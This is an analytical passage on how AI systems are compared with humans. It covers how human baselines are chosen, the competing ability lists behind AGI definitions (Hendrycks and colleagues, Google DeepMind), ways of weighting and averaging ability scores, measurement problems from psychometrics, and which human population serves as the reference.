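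GDPval, which OpenAI released in 2025, compares legal briefs, engineering designs and other finished work by machines and by professionals from 44 occupations. The professionals, who had an average of 14 years' experience, set the tasks and produced the human versions. Others from the same occupation then compared each human version with a machine's, without knowing which was which. They rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, as good as or better than the human's in just under 48% of cases.

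If ties count in the machine's favour, a machine that is level with professionals will score slightly above 50%. For example, if two equally good professionals each win 45% of comparisons and tie the other 10%, each has "won or tied" 55%. The graders in GDPval also agreed with one another only about 71% of the time, so part of any result depends on which professionals did the judging.

A stricter standard uses the best human attempt. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) used it in *TasteVal*, a test of how well a model plans experiments in AI research. They recruited 24 researchers who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and paid them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field beforehand. They paired each researcher with a fixed AI system that wrote and ran the code, so that programming skill wouldn't affect the result. The researchers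 could use up to 40 hours of computing time on a single processor, the same limit as the models, and could not use AI to design or interpret experiments.

At least two people attempted each of the eight tasks, and the best attempt became the human baseline. If that attempt took 20 hours of computing to reach a certain score and a model took 10, the model's "compute multiplier" is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost of a human attempt. The interval comes from resampling the tasks and the model's runs, so it doesn't include uncertainty about which researchers took part.

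That uncertainty could be large because the best of a few attempts, like the second-best player in ARC-AGI-3's original rule, depends on how many people take part. The best of n people drawn at random from a profession will on average be better than a fraction n/(n + 1) of it, which is 67% for two people, 75% for three, and 91% for ten. With 24 researchers and eight tasks, TasteVal's baseline is probably near 75%. An average avoids this problem, but in a test like TasteVal a few poor attempts by tired or unlucky people would lower the standard and make the machine look better.

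Readers need to know which of these choices a developer has made, even though none of them is wrong. In 2025, McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological abilities. Under STREAM, developers should describe the people behind a human baseline and how they were tested, or explain why there is no baseline. The same information would be useful for tests in other fields.

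### A ladder of expertise

Another approach is to compare a machine with several levels of skill in a profession instead of a single standard. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed such a scale in 2023. A "competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" system reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" system reaches the 99th, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone.

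Existing human baselines include too few people to show how the best professionals perform. If three researchers attempt a task, the chance that at least one belongs to the top tenth of the profession is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. For the top hundredth it is 3%. Placing a model at the 99th percentile would take hundreds of people drawn fairly from the whole profession, and volunteers who agree to a week of testing are unlikely to be typical of it. So when a model beats the best of three attempts, as Opus 5.5 did on TasteVal, it is probably above the median, but how far above is mostly a guess.

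The rungs are also a weaker guide to jobs than their names suggest. By definition, a system that passes the median skilled adult outperforms half of all skilled adults, but most of those millions of people are still employed. This is partly because a job includes many tasks, some of which no benchmark covers, and because an employee who knows the firm can be worth more than a more talented stranger, as METR's maintainers were. OpenAI reports that people are still central to its research, and it was hiring more safety researchers during 2026 while its agents were improving.

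However, those workers kept their jobs when the only alternative was to hire someone better at a higher wage. A machine at the same level may cost far less. Kwa and colleagues found in 2025 that more than 80% of models' successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human engineer would have charged for the same task. An employer deciding whether to replace someone would want to know the machine's price, how often it fails, and how long it takes a person to notice, none of which a percentile measures.

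## Choosing which abilities count

METR's time horizons mostly cover software, and TasteVal covers one part of a researcher's job. Claiming that a machine matches people in general requires a much longer reference set of abilities. Two groups have proposed one, each with ten entries. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI at least equal to a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", and takes its list from an established theory of human intelligence. Gary Marcus is one of its 33 authors, so he had already endorsed a definition when he complained in September 2026 that claims of AGI came without one. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, bases a different list on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science.

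### A theory built from correlations

Hendrycks and colleagues used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which grew out of the psychologist Charles Spearman's 1904 observation that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Spearman proposed that a single general ability, g, was responsible. But some pairs of tests correlate more strongly than others. For example, if a large group took two vocabulary tests and two puzzle tests, scores might correlate at 0.6 within each pair but at only 0.3 between a vocabulary test and a puzzle test. A psychologist could tell from these correlations which tests belong together without seeing the questions.

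Factor analysis does this for dozens of tests at once by finding a few underlying scores that would explain the correlations. The related method of principal component analysis finds the weighted total that captures the most variation between people, then a second total that captures the most of what remains. In the example, the first component is the sum of all four tests, which accounts for (1 + 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.3)/4, or 55%, of the variation. The second is the vocabulary total minus the puzzle total, which accounts for (1 + 0.6 − 0.3 − 0.3)/4, or 25%. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), the first component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in tests of people.

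Raymond Cattell and John Horn separated fluid ability, used for unfamiliar problems, from crystallised ability, which comes from learning. Horn later added other abilities. John Carroll combined hundreds of published data sets, as *Individual differences in the learning potential of human beings* recounts. *Carroll’s Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years* describes this as a decade-long project. In 1993 he published the resulting hierarchy, with g at the top, eight broad abilities in the middle and more than 70 narrow ones below.

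Horn and Carroll used different approaches but arrived at nearly the same eight to ten broad abilities, according to *The Precipitous Decline in Reasoning and Other Key Abilities with Age*. That is good evidence that the list doesn't depend on one researcher's habits. Carroll accepted g, however, while Horn and Cattell rejected it. *Giftedness* credits Kevin McGrew, who also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, with merging the two theories in 1997. Psychologists are still revising the merged theory. Some leading experts now count as many as 20 broad abilities, and a recent version lists 17, three of which, including touch, are unconfirmed.

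Factor analysis relies on correlations between test scores, so it can find only abilities in which people differ. If everybody could remember equally well what they did this morning, everyone would get full marks on a test of that ability, and the scores would correlate with nothing. Factor analysis would miss the ability however much people relied on it, and so would a checklist for machines based on its results.

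### Ten abilities at 10% each

Hendrycks and colleagues give each ability a tenth of the total "AGI score" and divide that tenth among narrower skills. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Ability | Examples of what it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Recognising letters, understanding documents, essays | 6% | 10% |
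| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, planning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding words, sounds and images in mind | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new names, stories and procedures | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas quickly, not inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Recognising, creating and reasoning about images | 0% | 4% |
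| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Reading, simple sums, reaction time | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

As of August 2026, the web page where Hendrycks and colleagues present the definition still lists only these two scores, so newer models such as GPT-6 Astra have no official AGI score.

The list leaves out motor skills and touch, because Hendrycks and colleagues want to measure the mind and not the quality of its sensors and actuators. They don't apply this distinction consistently. In one of their speed tests, the machine has to draw as many circles as it can with a mouse in 20 seconds, and the list also includes the quality of its synthesised voice.

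CHC includes smell, touch, movement and the sense of one's own body, so these omissions don't follow from the theory. Other researchers have taken different lists from it. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) keeps five domains, one of them sensory and motor, and scores a machine 0, 0.5 or 1 in each. In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues reduce Hendrycks's ten domains to two, fluid and crystallised intelligence, because they need a model simple enough to analyse mathematically.

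Hendrycks and colleagues say they want abilities that well-educated people frequently have, not a pooled standard that combines the knowledge of all such people. But choosing common abilities one at a time produces something close to a majority standard, which may be more than any individual can meet. Their sample questions ask for the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the use of contrapposto in ancient sculpture. Many educated adults could answer one of these, but probably very few could answer all three. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered everything tested, not just someone with a degree.

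Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks and give examples instead of fixing a set of questions. This lets evaluators use the best tests available and makes it harder for companies to train models on the answers. But it also makes results less reproducible, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect that different people may grade the same machine differently.

### Google DeepMind's profiles and percentiles

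Burnell and colleagues say that earlier proposals, including the AGI score, cover too little of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. Their list has eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movements), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and resisting impulses. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

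The two lists differ in more than their names.

| | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | A tenth of the score | Measured separately |
| Mathematics | A tenth of the score | No faculty of its own |
| Metacognition | No separate ability | A faculty |
| Motor control | Left out | Part of generation |
| Touch and smell | Left out | Mentioned as useful, not yet worked out |
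| Web search | Can hide a weak memory | Part of the system if built in |
| Result | A profile and a total | A profile only |

Burnell and colleagues propose testing each faculty with several tasks that vary in format and difficulty. The tasks should be held out, so that developers never see them and can't train on them, and an independent party should check the tasks and the results. A large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would do the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools. For each faculty, the machine's score is the percentage of these people it outperforms.

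So far this is a plan. Burnell and colleagues present profiles only for three hypothetical systems, and they say that good tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition are still largely missing.

They describe a system that scores above the median on all ten faculties as matching the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample. That is true for each faculty separately, but not for all ten together. Suppose a machine scores exactly at the median on every faculty. It matches a person on all ten only if that person scores at or below the median on every one. If the faculties were unrelated, only 0.5¹⁰ of people, or one in 1,024, would do so. If every pair correlated at 0.5 and scores followed bell curves, one in eleven would, so most people would still beat the machine on at least one faculty.

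The problem nearly disappears at the top of the scale. If a machine is at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties, at most 1% of people outperform it on each, so at most 10% outperform it on at least one. Burnell and colleagues therefore have a stronger case for saying that such a machine matches almost anyone in the sample. They considered requiring it to beat the best person on each faculty, but the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to calculate.

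Burnell and colleagues treat speed, propensities and creativity separately from the faculties. Speed is partly cognitive, since a good strategy saves time, but it also depends on hardware and network connections. The researchers still want to measure it everywhere, because a correct answer can come too late, such as when a self-driving car has to notice a hazard. Propensities are what a system tends to do, such as take risks, rather than what it can do. A creative product has to be new and good, and people disagree about what is good, so the researchers prefer to test abilities that contribute to creativity, such as switching between ways of thinking.

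Researchers disagree about how to treat web search when testing a model. Hendrycks and colleagues call it a "contortion" when a model uses search to make up for unreliable recall, or a very long prompt to make up for its inability to store memories. Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind would test the whole system, including built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose the parts and users never use the model without them. They admit that a history test then measures the ability to search, and say that the human participants should at least have the same tools. Hendrycks's approach is better for identifying what a model lacks, and Burnell's is better for predicting what a product will do.

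### How weights and averages change the score

Even with equal weights, the score depends on how the abilities are divided. *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics* explains that psychologists split long-term retrieval, once a single ability in CHC, into learning efficiency and retrieval fluency. Hendrycks and colleagues follow the newer division, so long-term memory makes up a fifth of their score. If they had kept long-term memory as one ability and averaged GPT-5's two results, GPT-5 would have scored 61% instead of 57%.

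Deliberate changes to the weights have larger effects. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics each counted for 20%, and the other seven abilities shared the remaining 40%, GPT-5 would score 74%. If the three kinds of memory had the 20% weights instead, it would score 44%. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable and recommend publishing the score for each ability.

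The type of average matters as much as the weights. Suppose one system scores 100, 100, 100 and 0 on four abilities, and another scores 75 on all four. The arithmetic mean is 75 for both. The geometric mean, which is the fourth root of the four scores multiplied together, is 0 for the uneven system and 75 for the even one. High scores can make up for low ones in an arithmetic mean, but nothing can make up for a zero in a geometric mean.

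Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that intelligence is only general if no essential ability is missing, and recalculates the AGI score using a family of means:

M = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Here the s values are the scores on the n abilities, and p controls how much strengths can compensate for weaknesses. Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, the formula approaches the geometric mean, and as p falls without limit, it approaches the lowest single score. Fourati's preferred measure averages the formula's results over all values of p from −1 to 1.

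| Mean | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (p = 1) | 27 | 58 |
| p = 0.5 | 16 | 50 |
| Geometric (p = 0) | 0 | 16 |
| Harmonic (p = −1) | 0 | 0 |
| Average over p from −1 to 1 | 7 | 24 |

Fourati starts from 58 for GPT-5, one point more than the total in Hendrycks and colleagues' table. GPT-5 scored zero on memory storage, so its geometric mean should be zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing every zero with a millionth of the full score, which gives a mean of 16. The result depends heavily on the replacement value. With a thousandth, the mean would be about 31, and with a trillionth it would be about 4. The preferred measure is much steadier and would fall only from 24 to about 22 if the zeros were left in place.

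Fourati's measure also penalizes a single very low score heavily. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a hypothetical system with perfect scores on nine abilities and zero on memory storage, which they say would have a kind of amnesia. It would score 90% on their measure but about 38% on Fourati's. Fourati also simulates raising GPT-5's storage score from 0 to 30, which would raise the arithmetic mean by only three points but bring the geometric mean up to about 55.

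Fourati argues that 24% is more accurate than 58%, citing GPT-5's score of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a separate test. This argument is weak because the ARC-AGI-2 percentages are in different units from the other two figures, and a test with easier puzzles would have seemed to confirm 58%.

Helen Keller's case is a stronger reason for caution. She was deaf and blind, yet she earned a university degree and wrote books. She would have scored zero on visual and auditory processing, so her geometric mean would be zero and her AGI score could not exceed 80%. Anyone who thinks she had general intelligence must either take those abilities off the list or let other abilities compensate for them. Fourati is probably right that an average understates how serious a defect it is when a machine can't retain anything new, but that is a reason to give memory special treatment, not to treat all ten abilities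 as indispensable.

If AGI means a score of exactly 100%, the weights and the type of mean don't affect whether a machine qualifies, because any of these averages reaches 100% only when every ability does. The weights and type of mean do affect how close a machine appears to be, and under a lower threshold they can determine whether it qualifies. A lower threshold would be reasonable, since real educated adults would presumably fall short of 100% too. DeepMind's profiles avoid weighting the ten faculties, but requiring a machine to pass the median on all of them is the strictest way to combine them, because the result depends only on the weakest faculty. The tasks within each faculty still need weights.

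### Whether human categories fit machines

CHC describes how abilities vary together among people, who have similar brains and mostly similar childhoods. The same abilities may not go together in a machine. GPT-5 gets full marks in mathematics and none for storing memories, a combination that would be extraordinary in a student.

One reply is that the abilities on a checklist don't need to be correlated. A driving examiner tests parking and motorway driving because drivers need both, whether or not people who are good at one are good at the other. This reply justifies the list as a record of what people can do, but anyone using it to assess a machine then has to test every skill or find out how skills are related in machines.

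Krakauer analysed AI models' benchmark scores as if the models were people taking a set of tests. The data cover 39 models and 14 benchmarks, but more than half of the results are missing. Among the eight benchmarks with enough overlap, all 28 pairs correlated positively. For the 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks of knowledge, science, mathematics and programming, the first component accounted for 90% of the variation, far more than in people.

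Much of that share comes from progress over time. Newer models are better at almost everything, just as older children are better than younger ones at both spelling and running. When Krakauer removed this trend, the share fell to 77%. An earlier study of 591 models by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found a share of about 66%. Models therefore have a general factor in the same statistical sense as people, although Ilić and Gignac preferred to call it achievement rather than intelligence.

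The factor may be weakening. It accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77% among those released in the following six months. Krakauer suggests that companies had begun to specialise. Each group had only seven models, so the drop could easily be due to which models happened to be included.

Even if models have a general factor, the abilities beneath it may not match those in CHC. After removing the general factor, Krakauer found that competition mathematics grouped with doctoral-level science, and school arithmetic with programming. CHC would place both mathematics tests under the same broad ability. Krakauer also found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, and concluded that models gain one ability at the expense of another. That conclusion is doubtful, because the method itself produces negative correlations. The first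 component, which was removed as the general factor, weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so what remains of each model's five scores adds up to roughly zero. The remaining correlations must therefore average about −0.25 whatever the models' abilities, and Krakauer's averaged −0.24.

A general factor also can't show that a machine's abilities are complete. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on memory storage. If every model scores zero on a test, the scores don't vary, so the test can't weaken the factor. For the same reason, an ability that all people share can't show up in CHC.

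Another difficulty is that the same question may measure different things in people and machines. GPT-4 got full marks for writing but zero for recognising letters, which includes questions such as which letter is missing from "do_r". Those results would be baffling in a person, but GPT-4 failed because language models receive text in chunks, not letter by letter. The question tests an early stage of reading in a child, whereas in GPT-4 it tests whether the model can work out how its chunks are spelled.

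Psychologists call the missing property measurement invariance. A question has it if people or machines with the same ability θ have the same chance of answering correctly, whichever group they belong to:

P(correct | θ, person) = P(correct | θ, machine)

The letter question clearly lacks it if θ is the ability to read and write. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) points out that a century of testing people has taught us how to give these tests consistently, but can't show that they measure the same ability in a machine.

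Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, explains the difficulty with a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far fits both the hypothesis that emeralds are green and the hypothesis that they are "grue", meaning green if first examined before a certain future date and blue if first examined later. Similarly, a high score on legal questions fits both "general legal reasoning" and "recognising patterns in questions drawn from familiar sources". Both descriptions predict the same results on the test but different results on a new kind of case, so adding more questions of the old kind does not help to choose between them.

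Testers can reduce this uncertainty by changing features that shouldn't matter. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rephrasing questions, and DeepMind's variety of formats serves the same purpose. Burnell and colleagues say they care about what a system accomplishes, not how. This is a fair answer if the result is only meant to describe the tasks tested. But they call the faculties they test "attention" and "memory" and expect a weakness in one to cause trouble in real work. They accept that researchers still have to demonstrate those connections.

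### Whether an ability is a quantity

The psychologist Joel Michell has argued since the 1990s that psychologists assign numbers to abilities without having shown that abilities are quantities. Length is a quantity because lengths add up, so two one-metre rods laid end to end match a two-metre rod. Two people's reasoning abilities can't be combined this way, so a score of 80 may indicate more reasoning than a score of 40 without indicating twice as much. Michell accepts that abilities could be quantities, but he considers this a scientific hypothesis that psychologists have mostly assumed.

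An indirect test of the hypothesis dates from 1964, when the psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey worked out what data must look like if two attributes, such as a person's ability and a question's difficulty, combine by addition. One condition is that if one person is more likely than another to answer one question correctly, they must not be less likely to answer any other question correctly. Comparisons between people and machines easily break this condition. A ten-year-old would have beaten GPT-4 at finding missing letters and lost to it at writing essays, so the two can't be ranked on a single scale of "reading and writing ability".

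If scores show only order, averages become unreliable. Suppose system A scores 90 and 20 on two abilities, and system B scores 50 on both. A is ahead on average, 55 to 50. Now replace each score s with 10√s, which leaves 0 and 100 unchanged and keeps the scores in the same order. B is now ahead, 70.7 to 69.8. If the scores show only order, both versions are equally correct. The geometric mean has a further problem because it requires a true zero. GPT-5 scored zero on storage because it failed the tasks, not because anyone measured its storage and found none.

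Michell's objection applies less to DeepMind's percentiles, because a machine that outperforms 60% of people still does so after any change of scale that preserves order. But Burnell and colleagues first have to combine results from several tasks into one score per faculty, and if they add the task scores, the objection applies to that step.

Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that their percentage is mainly a weighted count of skills, and that anyone can count skills without believing that reasoning is a distinct entity. That is correct, but it means that 57% is only GPT-5's score on their checklist. The phrase "AGI score" misleadingly suggests that GPT-5 has 57% of an adult's intelligence.

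Psychologists usually defend intelligence tests by pointing out that scores predict success at school and work. A measure can be useful in this way before anyone has settled what kind of scale it is. The same defence would apply to machines only if someone showed that the AGI score predicts how well machines do on other tasks.

### A framework for judging definitions

In June 2026, Aguilera Briones proposed comparing definitions of AGI by how well they could settle a public dispute. The five criteria are whether competent people could agree on the result of a test, and whether the definition requires breadth, specifies whether the machine must act on its own initiative, specifies the standard of comparison, and keeps the same meaning over time.

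| What the definition counts | Testable | Broad | Clear about autonomy | Clear standard | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating people at chosen tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Replacing paid work | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels of skill and breadth | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| A profile of human abilities | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
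| Learning new skills efficiently | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

The fourth row represents Hendrycks and colleagues, and two of its high marks seem generous. They expect graders to disagree, which counts against the mark for "testable", and their well-educated adult is someone who has mastered every item, which makes the standard less clear than it sounds. Aguilera Briones assigned all the marks alone and says independent raters still need to try the method.

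The framework is more convincing when Aguilera Briones applies it to the claim that language models are already AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many tasks. The claim holds if models are compared with the adult on each task separately. It fails under Hendrycks's definition, which requires the complete set of abilities that such an adult has, because the models of 2025 lacked some of them. People can therefore agree on the reference population and every test result but still disagree about whether the models are AGI.

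Aguilera Briones also asks who wrote a definition, who benefits from it, who certifies success, who checks the result and who may change the rules. CHC does well on the first two questions, because psychologists developed it long before anyone could profit from a machine's score. That independence covers the original list, but not the decisions Hendrycks and colleagues made about which parts to drop, how to adapt the tests and how much each ability should count.

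## Choosing the population, from educated adults to everyone alive

After choosing which abilities to test, researchers still have to decide whose performance to compare with the machine's. Burnell and colleagues propose sampling adults with at least an upper secondary education. Other proposed populations range from people who already have the skill being tested to everyone alive. In practice, researchers often test whoever is easy to recruit.

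### Who the "humans" are

In *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) drew on research about measurement and AI evaluation to write a checklist for designing, running and reporting human baselines. They applied it to 115 existing baselines and concluded that the usual methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support claims of "super-human" performance. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), which Kevin Wei also co-wrote, lists the common faults as small or convenience samples, different questions for people and models, and no estimate of uncertainty.

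Recent benchmarks use the word "human" for very different groups. In *AwarenessBench* (2026), a test of language models' cognitive abilities, it means 36 people: 12 high-school students, 12 doctoral students and 12 IT engineers. In *GAIN* (2026), which tests whether models comply with a rule, deviate from it or refer the decision to someone else, it means crowd workers aged 23 or over with work experience, excluding students and full-time homemakers.

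Recruiting people until the results stop changing doesn't make a sample representative. *PICon* (2026), which questions AI personas to see whether their answers stay consistent, recruited 63 human participants by snowball sampling, in which participants bring in people they know. Recruitment stopped when a new wave no longer changed the averages significantly. This test was easy to pass because it compared each cumulative sample with the previous one, and 53 of the 63 people in the final sample were also in the one before it. Even a stricter test would only have shown that the averages were precise for this circle of people. Most were in their twenties to forties, and Koreans were overrepresented.

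*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) had a larger sample, 517 English speakers from Prolific, and collected 20 attempts at each problem. Many participants seemed to make little effort, so the researchers used the 80th-percentile score on each problem as the score of "the average engaged human". On a problem marked simply right or wrong, this rule would credit the average engaged human with a correct answer whenever more than about a fifth of participants solved it. Someone who reached the 80th percentile on every problem would be far above average, so the rule probably overcorrects for low effort. The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) asks developers to justify using any human statistic other than the mean or the measure they use for the model.

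### Western, educated and often undergraduate

Psychologists have had this problem for much longer. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010), in *The Weirdest People in the World?*, used the acronym WEIRD for people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. They cite a survey of leading psychology journals from 2003 to 2007, in which 68% of participants came from the United States and 96% from Western industrialised countries, home to 12% of the world's population. In the main journal of social psychology, two-thirds of the American samples consisted entirely of psychology undergraduates. Henrich and colleagues calculate that an American undergraduate was more than 4,000 times as likely to take part in a study as someone outside the West.

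Henrich and colleagues compared societies in areas that researchers had assumed to be universal, such as visual perception, fairness and spatial reasoning. Results often varied considerably, and WEIRD people were frequently at one extreme, so students can't be assumed to be typical of humanity. One example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal. Researchers have since re-examined that example critically, according to *Global minds and local contexts*, but the argument doesn't depend on it alone. Henrich and colleagues also expect people everywhere to have a great deal in common, but they argue that studying only Western students can't show which findings are universal.

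Petrutiu, Birney and colleagues (2026), in *WEIRD but Also Inconsistent*, examined 1,293 samples in five British psychology journals from 2021 to 2023. About 68% were Western, 19% came from elsewhere, and 13% had no stated country. Students alone made up only 19% of the samples, but 37% came from crowdsourcing websites, whose workers tend to be younger and better educated than other people in their countries.

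How much this matters for a human baseline depends on the task. On school-like questions, Western students will probably score higher than the world as a whole, so a machine that beats them would very likely beat the world too. On questions about what is fair or polite, it isn't clear what a higher score would mean. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents can stand in for participants in psychology experiments, takes its human results mainly from 12 studies from 1946 to 2007. All but one used university students, chiefly from the United States, Britain, Canada and the Netherlands. *HumanStudy-Bench* warns that an agent that matches these results hasn't necessarily matched people in general.

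Language models resemble some populations more than others. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) compared five models' answers to questions about values with answers from people in many countries. The models' answers tended to be closer to those of people in WEIRD countries, with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the closest and the multilingual model BLOOM the least close. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), researchers told models to answer as a "typical person", and the answers fell among the Catholic European countries on a widely used map of cultural values. When the researchers named a country, the answers still fell short of that country's position and varied less than real people's answers. A benchmark with a Western human sample may therefore make these models look more humanlike than a benchmark with a sample from elsewhere would.

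### A different population for each task

DeepMind's 2023 scale, which runs up to "expert" and "superhuman", was an early attempt to specify which people a machine has to match. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the scale, noted that a common definition of AGI, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, leaves open "what tasks?" and "which people?". The scale answers the second question separately for each task. Its percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so a machine's English writing is compared only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. A lower level, "emerging", is for machines that equal or slightly exceed an unskilled person. Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT "emerging" overall in September 2023, but "competent" at short essays and simple programming.

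The same rank among skilled people can represent very different achievements. Suppose one adult in five can write English and one in 500 can read chest X-rays, and nobody without the skill does better than the median person who has it. A machine at the skilled median then outperforms 90% of all adults at writing English and 99.9% at reading X-rays. The machine's rank also depends on how much skill a person needs to count as skilled. If testers include medical students among the readers of X-rays, the median falls, and the machine may rank higher without having improved.

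An employer may want this comparison, because the alternative to a machine that reads X-rays is a radiologist, not a randomly chosen adult. The scale is less useful for comparing one machine's abilities, since a machine rated "competent" at both writing and radiology has outperformed half of a different population in each.

### Everyone alive

Romero and colleagues use one population, everyone alive, for every task. They rate a question by p, the share of the world's people who would answer it correctly under exam conditions, and convert this share into a level of difficulty:

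L = −log_B(p)

The base B is the factor by which the share of people who succeed falls from one level to the next. With B = 10, a question that everyone can answer is at level 0, one that a tenth of people can answer is at level 1, and one that a hundredth can is at level 2. A question that 60% of a school sample answered correctly would be at level 0.22. If only 30% of the world's people can answer it, it belongs at level 0.52. Halving the share always adds 0.30, whether it falls from 60% to 30% or from 2% to 1%.

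In part of their analysis, Romero and colleagues use a version of the formula that adds half a level. It would put the same question at 0.72 for the school sample and 1.02 for the world. Adding a constant doesn't change the distance between questions, but anyone comparing levels needs to know which version produced them.

A level describes a question, not a person. Two level-2 questions may each be answerable by a different 1% of people, so a machine that answers both could be doing something that far fewer than 1% of people can do.

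The human results come from five existing tests.

| Test | Who took it | Questions used |
|---|---|---|
| PISA | 15-year-olds at school in 57 countries | 64 |
| TIMSS | Schoolchildren aged about 9 to 14 in dozens of countries | 300 |
| ICAR | Mainly volunteers in their twenties, many of them American students | 25 |
| UK Biobank | British adults aged 40 to 69 | 13 |
| ReliabilityBench | 189 people in the United States and Britain | 401 |

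None of these samples is close to a cross-section of humanity, so Romero and colleagues asked five language models to estimate what percentage of the world's population would succeed at each question in similar conditions. They gave the models the question's text, a description of the people who had taken the test, and their success rate. In one example, 19% of PISA students could work out a man's walking speed from the length of his steps. They told the models to consider age, schooling, health, forgetting and cognitive decline, and wrote each prompt in 27 ways to check whether the wording mattered.

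They also had a language model rate how much each question demands of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge, using ADeLe, a published set of descriptions for levels from 0 to 5 or more. ADeLe's creators had assumed each step up meant about a tenfold drop in the share of people who succeed. For a given ability, Romero and colleagues took the questions that mainly demanded it, averaged their estimated difficulty at each step, and fitted a straight line. A slope of m gives B = 10^m.

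The bases differed widely. With each step up the ADeLe scale, the share of people who succeed falls by a factor of about 32 for volume (how long a task takes), 17 for attention, 5 for knowledge and only 1.6 for comprehension. "Level 4" would be much rarer in attention than in comprehension, so a profile that puts the two side by side would mislead readers unless they were converted to a common unit.

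The figures are rough, since each line passes through at most five averages. For social cognition, the slope was negative, so questions with higher ratings turned out to be easier. Romero and colleagues attribute this to having too few hard examples. Changing the base also does not correct where the lines start. Nearly everyone should succeed at step 0, so the lines should start close to zero, but the line for comprehension starts at 1.0 and the one for spatial reasoning at almost 2.

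Romero and colleagues acknowledge that "everyone alive" includes babies and people with age-related cognitive decline, which may make the standard easier for AI to meet than one based on healthy, educated adults. On a logarithmic scale the effect is modest. If a quarter of the world's people are too young to answer a question, including them multiplies p by 0.75 and adds 0.12 to the level, however hard the question is. But including them can make a claim about "most people" false. If 60% of everyone else can answer a question, only 45% of all people can, so a standard based on what most people can do would no longer include it.

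Romero and colleagues also warn that India and China could dominate the result and hide what people in small countries or minority groups know. The standard will also change as schooling spreads and populations age. Including everyone still leaves the test conditions to be decided. A person who can't read will fail a written reasoning problem, however well they reason, unless somebody reads it to them.

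### How well language models estimate human results

No one has given these questions to a representative sample of the world's population, so Romero and colleagues tested the method on a smaller problem whose answer they already knew. They told the models how a subgroup had done, such as the younger participants or the pupils of one country, and asked for the success rate of the whole sample. The table compares the models' average errors with the error from assuming that the whole sample had the same success rate as the subgroup.

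| Test | Language models | Subgroup's rate left unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| ICAR | 3 to 4 percentage points | 6.8 points |
| TIMSS | 12 to 16 points | 12.9 points |

The models removed roughly half of the error on ICAR but were of little use on TIMSS. The subgroup's own results also correlated better with the whole sample's (0.83) than the best model's estimates did (0.71). Both tests were easier than the real task, because each subgroup was part of the sample it was used to predict, whereas most of the world's people are quite unlike the volunteers who took ICAR.

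Errors of this size matter most for hard questions. If 15% of the world could answer a question and the estimate is off by 12 percentage points, it will be either 3% or 27%, which puts the question at level 1.5 or level 0.6. At level 3 and above, at most one person in a thousand should succeed. A method with an average error of 3 points may be more accurate on such questions than on easier ones, but these tests give little evidence that it is.

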